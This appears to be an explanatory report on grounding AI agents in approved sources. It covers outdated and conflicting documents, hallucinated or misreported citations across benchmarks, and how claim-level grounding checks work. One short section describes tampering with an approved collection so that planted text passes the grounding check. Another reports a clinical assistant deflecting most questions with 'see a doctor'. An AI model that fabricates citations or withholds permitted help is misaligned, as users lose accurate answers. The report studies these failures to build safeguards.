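Dating the documents is not enough to stop models from following outdated guidance. In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals, kept the old document unchanged, and varied only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. A model that understood the dates should have followed the document before the reversal and dropped it afterwards, but with dates alone the models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen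 model switched correctly in all 50 cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched correctly in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less. The models were choosing between two fixed answers, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to free conversation.

The result is a good reason to include "in force" and "superseded by" in the register and to copy them into the model's input alongside the text. Better still, software can use these fields to select the right version before the search, which similarity search can't do on its own. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions get almost the same similarity score for a question about the policy. The same paper reports that VersionRAG, which tracks how documents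 change between versions, answered 90% of a set of version questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

All of this depends on someone filling in the fields. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher, which cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. The airline's 48-hour problem has no technical fix, because no field in the register had changed. The head of refunds would have to make publishing version 8 part of the decision, so that the new deadline takes effect only when version 8 is in the register.

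### Conflicting sources

Two approved sources can look current and still disagree. For example, an airline's refund policy might give 24 hours, while a help page that another team maintains gives 48. If the register lists both as approved for refund terms but doesn't rank them, the agent can ground either answer in an approved source.

Such conflicts are common in large collections. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a study in which the evidence retrieved for 25% of open-domain questions was contradictory, even when the question was unambiguous. A short, maintained register should have fewer conflicts, but ordinary office records probably don't, because people correct a figure in one place but not in another.

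Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, simulated workplaces of this kind. They built 30 projects from public papers and reports, and generated 7,140 messages, emails, notes, slides and figures in which the old values remain after each correction. Of the 1,613 questions, 212 are about which of several conflicting values applies, and another 212 are about earlier states, such as what a deadline was at 14:00. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the ten models overall, answered 36.3% of the first group and 32.5% of the second correctly when given the ten records that a search ranked highest. With 50 records the scores rose to 55.2% and 56.1%, so many of the failures with ten records probably came from the search missing evidence.

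Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, put contradictory passages directly into the input, so a failed search could not explain why a model missed the conflict. They tested 13 models, all older than GPT-5.6 Sol, on 309 such cases drawn from or modelled on a company's real queries. The best model recognised the contradiction in 44.3% of cases and the worst in 18.5%. All 13 did better on cases whose prompt included a rule for handling conflicts, such as citing both reports when they disagree. Miao and colleagues did not assign the rules at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways, but a written rule is easy to add.

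An agent that overlooks a conflict may also act on the wrong record. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with tools and databases. In one group of tasks, the records held an expired and a current contact for the same person, and the user asked for the expired one. In another, a shop customer gave an email address that matched an account but a name that didn't. Gemini 3 Flash did best on the expired contacts, with 80% success, but had only 51% success on the mismatched customers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 57% success on the expired contacts and 73% on the mismatched customers. Success on one kind of conflict didn't predict success on the other. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

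The airline should therefore not let the model resolve conflicts between sources. Where the register ranks the sources, software can apply the ranking before the model receives any text, by removing the help page from searches about refund terms. If two sources of equal rank disagree, the agent escalates and the owners correct one of them. But some disagreements can't be settled by correcting a source. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) separates outdated information from conflicting opinions and research results. A ranking resolves conflicts caused by outdated information. When experts honestly disagree, a ranking would hide the disagreement, so the agent should report both views.

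### Control over who can change a source

Someone may also alter a source on purpose. Any person or program able to add text to an approved collection can get that text into the agent's answers, and the grounding check will pass it because it matches the source. Microsoft acknowledges that its groundedness detection doesn't prevent such tampering. But the check links each answer to a particular document, which helps investigators trace a suspicious answer to its origin.

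The main defence is to control who may write to the collection. The airline lets only the people named in the register make changes, has a second person approve each change, and keeps earlier versions so that it can undo a change. Customer emails and reviews must stay out of the collection because outsiders write them. These controls do not protect an agent that searches the open web.

### Sufficient context

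Even an accurate, current source doesn't help if the passages in the model's input don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if the passages contain enough information for some plausible, definite answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. For example, version 7 of the policy is insufficient for the question "Is my fare refundable?" because it doesn't show when the customer booked. Adding the booking record makes the context sufficient.

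The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so the outdated version 7 is sufficient context for "24 hours". Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which needs a claim to compare with the text. Software can judge sufficiency before the agent writes anything, and so prevent it from drafting an answer the context can't support.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, according to whether the passages supplied with each one gave sufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example, matched these labels 93% of the time. The researchers then recorded how models answered the 63 questions with sufficient context and the 52 without.

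| Model | Sufficient: correct / wrong / no answer | Insufficient: correct / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 14.3% / 1.6% | 9.6% / 40.4% / 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 12.7% / 4.8% | 23.1% / 15.4% / 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 3.2% / 11.1% | 9.6% / 36.5% / 53.8% |

The models are two years old and the groups are small, so the rates are of historical interest, but the pattern still matters. Gemini and Claude gave far more wrong answers when the passages lacked enough information, even though they could always decline to answer. On larger public question sets, strong models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by guessing.

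Later studies disagree on whether retrieval makes models more or less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Without one small model, Hermes3-3B, average abstention falls by only about 2.5 points. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 40 model configurations and found that a single search raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. But when the models could search repeatedly, the figure was 46.4%, and Xie and colleagues likewise saw abstention by one model, o4-mini, decline as they allowed more searches. Whichever result holds, an agent may keep searching until it finds something usable,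 which is a reason to judge separately whether the evidence is sufficient instead of trusting the agent to stop.

The register may contain the answer even when the verdict is "insufficient", because the search can miss it. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites an analysis of an older question set, TyDi QA, in which failed searches accounted for 50–74% of the questions marked unanswerable. When the airline's refunds desk receives an escalated question, staff should record whether the policy already contained the answer. If it did, the airline needs to improve its search rather than add a source.

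### The cost of a short list

A narrow register leaves more questions unanswered. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, before the relaunch of a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered each of 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and once from the open web. Five social-science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

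| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, where the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The web's lead in accuracy comes largely from the unanswered questions, because reviewers often marked refusals down on accuracy too. Among answers that addressed the question, the 89% and 85% don't differ significantly. The short list roughly halved the number of questions answered without demonstrably improving accuracy. It did provide better sources, but the last row isn't a fair comparison because reviewers could flag an approved article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. They also knew which system had produced each answer.

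The articles dated from 2011–2013, and many of the questions concerned a referendum in 2026. Part of the 48.5% is therefore due to the collection being out of date rather than small. An up-to-date collection of the same size would presumably have done better.

If a model can search the whole web, telling it which sites to prefer does not confine it to them. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. An organisation that wants to restrict an agent to the sources in its register has to enforce that restriction in the search software.

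Adding approved documents increases coverage. *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) enlarged a collection in steps and found that models of every size tested could answer more of the questions they couldn't answer without retrieval. But each addition gives the system more text to search. In an experiment in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), the passage containing the answer ranked first in 69% of searches through 10 passages and in 27% of searches through 2,489. The experiment used one simple search method on 143 questions. It didn't measure the final answers, so it doesn't show how many would become wrong.

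Filtering by the register reduces this problem, because an agent asked about refunds searches only the sources approved for refund terms, however many others the airline has. The airline can start with a short list and extend it using the log of unanswered questions. If passengers keep asking how long a refund takes to arrive, the finance team can write down the answer, name an owner for it and add it to the register.

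## How many false claims remain when an AI system answers from sources?

An agent with accurate, current sources can still misread them, add details they don't contain or cite documents that don't exist. An organisation most needs to know the residual error rate, which is the share of false claims among those released to users after all checks. Researchers rarely measure it. Most count claims that the sources don't support, while others count answers with any serious fault, or answers that leave something out. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error, who judged it and which models wrote the answers.

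### Missing references and misreported ones

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test published in February, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Every question included an instruction to cite sources. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-ups, so each conversation had three turns. To save money, the researchers scored only about 500 of the 950 conversations per model.

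In law, research and medicine, a judge model (GPT-5-mini) checked up to five claims from each answer. It searched for the cited source and read the full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference didn't exist as cited, or if the source supported the claim only partly or not at all. A statement that the answering model would need to look something up didn't count. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge failed a whole programming answer if it contained an invented package, import or function.

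Only two models were tested both with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of claims (or, for programming, answers) that the judge marked as hallucinated.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
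| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average rate of false claims, from 60% to 30%. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law and for Opus in programming.

Opus's 60% can include true statements, because a true statement with a garbled reference counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to cite from memory. The questions were also deliberately hard. For example, half of the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations.

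A reference can fail because the source does not exist or because the source does not support the claim. In one example, SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was described as covering time-sensitive knowledge, with a citation to a real paper about it. The paper specifies that the answers should not change over time. Anyone who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

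For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting those failures from the total leaves the claims whose reference was real but did not support them.

| Research questions, % of claims | Reference fails | Real reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
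| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |

With search, about four-fifths of the bad references disappeared in both models. Opus also misreported real sources half as often, but GPT-5.2 Thinking hardly improved on this. One likely reason is that the models couldn't open the PDFs they found, and most research papers are PDFs. GPT cited more research papers and Opus cited more encyclopaedic pages, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

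In law, research and medicine, error rates also rose in later turns of a conversation. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of a model's incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Catching a bad reference early and keeping it out of the model's later input should prevent some of these repeats.

Both models date from late 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Newer and larger models did better within each family. For example, GPT-5 averaged 71.8% without search or extended reasoning, and GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8%. A current model would probably score even lower, but measuring the difference would require rerunning the test.

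### Answers from a vetted collection

HalluHard let models search the open web, whereas a grounding requirement limits them to approved sources. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a system closer to that requirement, an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device and answers from 87 documents, mostly clinical guidelines. The assistant is a research prototype, and a planned field test did not go ahead.

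Ren first tested whether the model, Google's small Gemma 4 E4B, stays within the passages it receives. Ren supplied passages already graded as relevant, so a failed search could not cause an error. The test produced 2,989 answers. Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations, flagged some of them, and GPT-5 sorted the flagged answers into contradictions of the passages, unsupported additions, omissions and refusals. Only contradictions and additions counted as hallucinations. With the prompt that Ren chose for the device, there were 44 contradictions and 55 additions, or 3.3% of answers. Qwen3.5-397B, a model roughly a hundred times larger, hallucinated in 3.7% of its answers with the same prompt.

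The second step removes Lynx's false alarms but can't catch errors that Lynx missed. To estimate those, Ren had GPT-5 reread a sample of 50 answers that Lynx had passed, and scaled up the result. This raised the estimated error rate from 3.3% to 23.1%.

Ren sets this second estimate aside because it penalises long answers. GPT-5 marked sound medical detail as unsupported whenever it was missing from the three supplied passages. With one prompt, Qwen had both the lowest rate on the first measure (0.97%) and the highest on the second (96.0%). The second measure is therefore a poor way to rank models or count false claims. It is still relevant to a strict grounding requirement, which also forbids sound medical detail that the approved passages don't contain. For judging compliance with such a rule, 3.3% is better treated as a minimum, and a sample of 50 is too small to establish the true figure.

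With the original prompt, the assistant deflected on 32.7% of 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya, typically by answering "see a doctor". Ren rewrote the prompt to require the assistant to state the first-line treatment before suggesting any referral. Deflections fell to 3.2%, and the answers contained 28% of the key facts in the experts' reference answers, up from 14%. But in the test with supplied passages, unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. An assistant that gives fewer definite answers has fewer chances to be wrong, so a low error rate can be a sign of an unhelpful system.

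The Kenyan cases also tested the system with live retrieval. A different judge model rated 15.7% of answers potentially harmful and one answer dangerous, though a second model judged the dangerous one to be correct first aid for choking. When Ren switched retrieval off, the share of answers rated potentially harmful stayed at about 16%, so the vetted guidelines made the answers no safer on these cases. The share of key facts in the answers rose from 28% to 33%. The model followed its passages fairly closely, but the passages often covered the right topic without the detail the nurse needed. A question about "severe nausea" in pregnancy retrieved a section that named the drugs. The same question with the term "hyperemesis gravidarum" retrieved a definition and a study exercise, and the answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

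GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, has far more users and answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK. Its latest version uses Anthropic's Claude models. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, as judged by subject experts and automated tools. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the second pilot but gives no sample size for the 90% figure.

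The assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% is not a count of false answers. Some of these answers were incomplete by design, because the assistant gives a partial answer when GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete one, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

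Some partial answers are misleading. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported answer that left out a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied to the user. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which is independent of the government, tested the assistant and found it helpful for pointing people to the right page but possibly limited in accuracy.

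GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure applied to the same questions, 79 out of every 100 would get an accurate answer, 9 would get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12, which the accuracy figure doesn't count, would get no answer.

GOV.UK Chat was restricted to official guidance from the start, when its results were worse. In the first experiment, described in the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), it produced a few hallucinations, and its answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The later gains came from better search, prompts and models. The service opened quietly to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026) and launched publicly in May.

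New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions from official pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, found that the chatbot gave advice that would lead businesses to break the law, for example that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The reporters chose their questions to probe for mistakes, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot was wrong. In January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he planned to shut it down.

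### Commercial tools for law and news

Legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Some sellers of such tools had promised that retrieval would eliminate hallucinations. To test this, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

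These products have changed since, so the percentages are now historical. HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, is a partial update because it took most of its legal questions from the same set. On HalluHard, Opus 4.5 with search failed on 33.0% of legal claims. This is only weak evidence of a lack of progress, because HalluHard counted claims instead of whole answers and tested general models on the open web instead of products with their own legal databases.

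For news, the largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% figure comes closest to a rate of false answers, although headlines repeated the 45%.

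### Developers' own figures

Developers publish much lower error rates for their models, but they choose the test and usually have another model grade the answers. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access marked 0.8% of claims as incorrect and 5.8% of responses as containing at least one major error.

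According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could be a drop from 4% to 1.9% or from 40% to 19%, so a buyer can't work out from it how many false claims to expect.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview on a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time and chose "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, about 27% of the answers it committed to were wrong. The 12.1% rate is useful for estimating how often users will get a false answer, and the 27% rate for deciding how far to trust an answer the model gives.

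### Why the rates can't be ranked

OpenAI's test counted 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims as errors, while HalluHard counted 38.2% with search. Both figures could be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary conversations, where many facts are well known, while HalluHard focused on obscure facts. OpenAI counted only incorrect claims, while HalluHard also counted true claims whose citations didn't support them.

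The other rates differ in similar ways.

| System | What the rate counts | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, Opus 4.5 with search | Mostly claims with a missing or unsupportive source | Model | 30.2% |
| MAM-AI, correct passages supplied | Answers with a contradiction or unsupported addition | Two models in turn | 3.3% |
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers that miss any published standard, including completeness | Experts and automated tools | 10% |
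| Legal tools, 2024 | Answers that are wrong or cite an unsupportive source | Researchers | 17–33% |
| News assistants, 2025 | Answers with major accuracy problems | Journalists | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI's test | Incorrect claims | Model | 0.8% |

MAM-AI looks three times as reliable as GOV.UK Chat in the last column partly because its test was easier. Ren excluded omissions, which make up much of GOV.UK Chat's 10%, and supplied the right passages in advance, while GOV.UK Chat has to find its own among hundreds of thousands of pages.

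The measured error rate also depends on whether researchers count false claims or answers that contain them. If 3% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim. Long answers therefore score worse when researchers count answers. Judges also make mistakes, which can shift a rate by several percentage points in either direction.

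Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on questions it answered from memory and 69.0% on a grounding test, where the model has to answer from a supplied document. These scores come from different tasks within the same benchmark, so the lower grounding score doesn't mean that the document made Gemini less accurate.

### How much error do sources remove?

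Measuring that effect requires asking the same model the same questions with and without sources. Only a few of these studies do so, and their results vary widely. In HalluHard, search cut the average hallucination rate by 50% for Opus and 29% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. By subject, the reduction ranged from about two-thirds for Opus in medicine and research to zero for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law. In the over-searching study by Xie and colleagues, models failed about 30% fewer of the answerable questions when they could search. In MAM-AI, providing vetted passages did not change the share of harmful answers. The legal tools did better than GPT-4 alone, but they may have run on other models, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to retrieval.

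These results don't show that retrieval reduces errors by a fixed proportion, so an organisation can't simply halve a developer's error rate because its agent uses retrieval. HalluHard probably also overstates how many *false* claims search removes, since part of the improvement came from repairing references for statements that may already have been true. To get a usable figure, the airline would have to put the same few hundred customer questions to its agent with and without the refund policy, and have someone who knows the policy check the claims.

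Search changes the kind of error more predictably than the number of errors. On HalluHard's research questions, about three-quarters of the hallucinated claims that Opus still made with search cited a real source, as did nearly nine-tenths of those from GPT-5.2 Thinking. A check that only confirms that each cited document exists would miss all of these claims.

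## How does a grounding check decide whether a source supports a claim?

To catch a misreported source, a check has to compare the claim with the source's text. Most checks follow the same six steps, and each step has a typical fault.

| Step | Typical fault |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the draft into claims | A condition drops out, or a claim never makes the list |
| 2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own | "It" or "yours" ends up pointing at the wrong thing |
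| 3. Select the passages to compare it with | The search misses the passage that matters |
| 4. Give each claim a verdict: supported, contradicted or not found | Similar wording passes for support |
| 5. Combine the verdicts | A good average hides one serious error |
| 6. Send, rewrite, withhold or escalate | A correction introduces a new error |

Suppose the airline's agent drafts this reply to a customer: "Basic fares can be refunded within 24 hours of booking, minus a $25 fee. I have refunded yours, and the money will arrive in 5 days." Under version 7 of the refund policy, basic fares are refundable without a fee within 24 hours of booking if departure is at least 7 days away.

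### How the method developed

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines when a source supports a sentence. A sentence s is "attributable" to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". The test does not assess whether P is right, and Rashkin and colleagues wanted source quality measured separately.

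In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to long answers. They had language models write short biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" that carry one piece of information each, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. They checked facts instead of whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

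Checking every fact is expensive. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110–150 words contains 26–41 facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130–205 comparisons. The paper presents a small model trained to make these comparisons, which matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Cloud companies now sell checks fast enough to run on every reply before the user sees it. Google Cloud says its own takes less than half a second. Researchers have returned to the first two steps, because the quality of the claim being checked limits the quality of the verdict.

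### Splitting the draft

Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, shows how a current splitter works. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe its stages. Software cuts the answer into sentences. A language model then discards whatever nobody could verify, such as opinions, resolves ambiguous wording where the context allows, and writes out the remaining claims. A good splitter would get four claims from the airline's draft:

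- Basic fares can be refunded within 24 hours of booking.
- The airline deducts a $25 fee from the refund.
- The airline has refunded this customer's basic fare.
- The money will arrive in 5 days.

Dropping part of a draft when splitting it into claims can cause either kind of error. If a draft states the refund terms correctly but the splitter drops "if departure is at least 7 days away", the check rejects a good answer (a false alarm). A false pass can occur if the draft adds "and the same applies to group bookings" and the splitter drops that addition, because the check then accepts the answer without testing the unsupported promise.

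Metropolitansky and Larson measured such losses by running four claim-extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. They listed the separate pieces of verifiable information in each sentence and counted how many the extracted claims covered. Claimify covered 87.6%, and an older method, VeriScore, covered 56.1%. A third method, DnD, covered 92.2%, but 11% of its claims didn't follow from the text they came from. All the methods ran on GPT-4o, so a current model would probably do better.

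Missing a claim during extraction slightly distorts a score in research, but in the airline's gateway it lets a statement reach the customer unchecked. Ordinary software can catch some of these omissions by checking that every number, date and "if" in the draft appears in at least one extracted claim.

It is less clear how finely to split claims. The airline's rule defines a claim as the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own, but Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, and the claim about California could yield "California exists". They also cite studies in which finer splitting didn't consistently improve fact-checking, and MiniCheck reached its accuracy on whole sentences. The airline could take a practical approach and stop splitting once each claim is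 something a customer could act on separately. The deadline and the fee would then need separate verdicts, but the existence of basic fares wouldn't.

### Making each claim readable on its own

A grounding check can't compare "he was 25 years old" with a source unless it is clear who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues add that "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still incomplete, because a reader needs to know when. Their full version is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

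In the airline's draft, the rewriting step has to replace "yours" with the customer's basic fare and its booking number, and "in 5 days" with 5 days from the date of the message. If the customer has two bookings and the step picks the wrong one, the check may find a payment for that booking and pass a false statement about the other.

Missing context can also lead the check to evidence about something else. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes someone called Miller as the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. If a splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search might find a Miller who designs buildings, and the check would return "supported" based on evidence about a different person.

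The Claimify paper tested whether missing context changes the verdict by checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. The verdict changed for about 12% of the claims Claimify extracted. Some of those changes may reflect differences between the two open-web searches rather than the added context. Confusion over names should be rarer in a short register of approved sources, but a check could still mix up two bookings or two fare types.

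When a sentence has no clear reading, Claimify labels it "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it, even if part of it is clear. This is sensible in a research tool that shouldn't guess. But a gateway that blocks only failed claims would send the sentence unchecked, so the airline should treat that label as "not found".

### Selecting the passages

The check next needs the right source for each claim. The register matches the claim about refund terms to the policy, and the claim that the refund was completed to the payment system. If the source is a long document, a search then picks the passages to check, so the check can miss a relevant one. Software company Gloo warns in its developer documentation that a check given only excerpts will reject a supported claim if the evidence is elsewhere in the document.

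The way a check treats several passages also affects the result. MiniCheck compares a claim with one document at a time and keeps the best result:

verdict(c) = max over j of M(Dⱼ, c)

where M is 1 if document Dⱼ supports claim c and 0 otherwise. One supporting document is enough. This rule has two weaknesses for the airline. "Your fare is refundable" needs the policy and the booking record together, so neither document supports it alone and the check raises a false alarm. The MiniCheck researchers suggest joining the documents in such cases. The other weakness is that a single outdated help page is enough to pass a wrong claim, whatever the policy states, unless the register has already excluded that page.

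Google Cloud accepts up to 200 passages of up to 10,000 characters each, and recommends splitting large documents for better results. A refund policy that fits within the character limit should still stay whole.

### Matching text and measuring similarity

Exact matching is the simplest method. Software searches the source for the quoted words, the number or the booking reference, and gets the same result every time. It would flag the $25 in the airline's draft because that amount appears nowhere in version 7. It also catches invented quotations and mistyped booking references, which a language model may miss.

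But matching doesn't check whether the numbers are attached to the right things. "Basic fares are refundable within 7 days of booking if departure is at least 24 hours away" uses only numbers from the policy but gets both conditions wrong. Even an exact quotation can mislead if it stops before the condition. Matching also wrongly flags harmless paraphrases, such as "one day" for "24 hours".

Embedding similarity tolerates paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Software compares two lists u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

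similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine similarity near 1 means that two texts are about much the same thing. Embeddings are therefore useful for finding passages but a poor basis for deciding whether a passage supports a claim, since "without a fee" and "minus a $25 fee" concern the same topic but differ on whether there is a fee. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) likewise notes that an unsupported answer can have a high cosine similarity to its evidence because the topics overlap.

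LatentAudit measures distance in a more refined way. It compares the evidence with the answering model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes, and gives more weight to directions in which supported answers rarely vary. The check takes under a millisecond, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an airline that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have. LatentAudit still had the most trouble detecting answers whose evidence was on the right topic but incomplete, and a reply that omits the seven-day condition is a similar case.

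### Entailment classifiers and judge models

An entailment classifier is a model trained to estimate whether a claim follows from a passage. For MiniCheck, a small model of this kind, GPT-4 wrote training documents in which a claimed fact followed only from two sentences taken together, then rewrote them with one of the two missing. MiniCheck learned to accept the claim when given the original document and reject it when given the rewritten one. A classifier trained this way should detect a swapped number or a missing piece of evidence, even when the claim and the source use different words.

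MiniCheck scores each claim and counts it as supported if the score is above 0.5. It has no separate verdict for contradictions because they were rare in its test data. A claim that conflicts with the source therefore gets the same label as a claim the source never mentions. The airline's rule treats these two cases differently, so applying it requires a classifier with three verdicts or a second check to separate them.

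The alternative is a judge model, a general language model that receives the evidence, the claim and written instructions. Yu and colleagues compared their own method with GPT-4o, which they gave an instruction of this form: "Is the answer fully supported by the evidence? Reply with SUPPORTED or UNSUPPORTED." An organisation can add its own rules to such a prompt, for instance that a missing condition counts as a contradiction. A judge can also combine several sources and explain its verdict.

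Metropolitansky and Larson ran a small comparison of the two approaches on the task of deciding whether an extracted claim follows from the original answer. They labelled 80 claims themselves. A prompted GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on 5 claims, while a 2020 entailment classifier's differed on 32 or 12, depending on how they set it up. The comparison doesn't show how a newer classifier would do.

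A judge costs more and takes longer. GPT-4o took about 5.3 seconds per answer in Yu and colleagues' test. A judge may also rely on what it learned about airlines in training instead of the policy it was given. A fluent explanation doesn't show that its verdict is right.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* has a fast mode that returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded" and a slower mode that explains what it flagged. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the slower one for development. The airline could use the slower mode in live service too, because its refunds staff need to know which claim failed.

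### Rules in formal logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check that translates a policy into logical rules, then uses a solver, a program that tests whether statements are logically consistent. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the defined rules.

A language model first extracts the rules from the source document. The airline's policy would become something like this:

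basic fare AND hours since booking ≤ 24 AND days to departure ≥ 7 → refundable without a fee

When a customer asks a question, several language models translate it and the draft answer into values for these variables. The solver then compares the values with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven possible results, and five of them depend on what the customer and the agent wrote. The examples below apply them to the airline.

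| Result | Example | AWS's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The customer booked a basic fare 3 hours ago and flies in 20 days. The agent answers that it is refundable without a fee. | Send the answer and log the rules that prove it |
| Invalid | The same customer is told that the refund isn't free. | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The customer hasn't mentioned the departure date, and the agent answers that the fare is refundable without a fee. | Add the missing condition, ask the customer, or send with a caveat |
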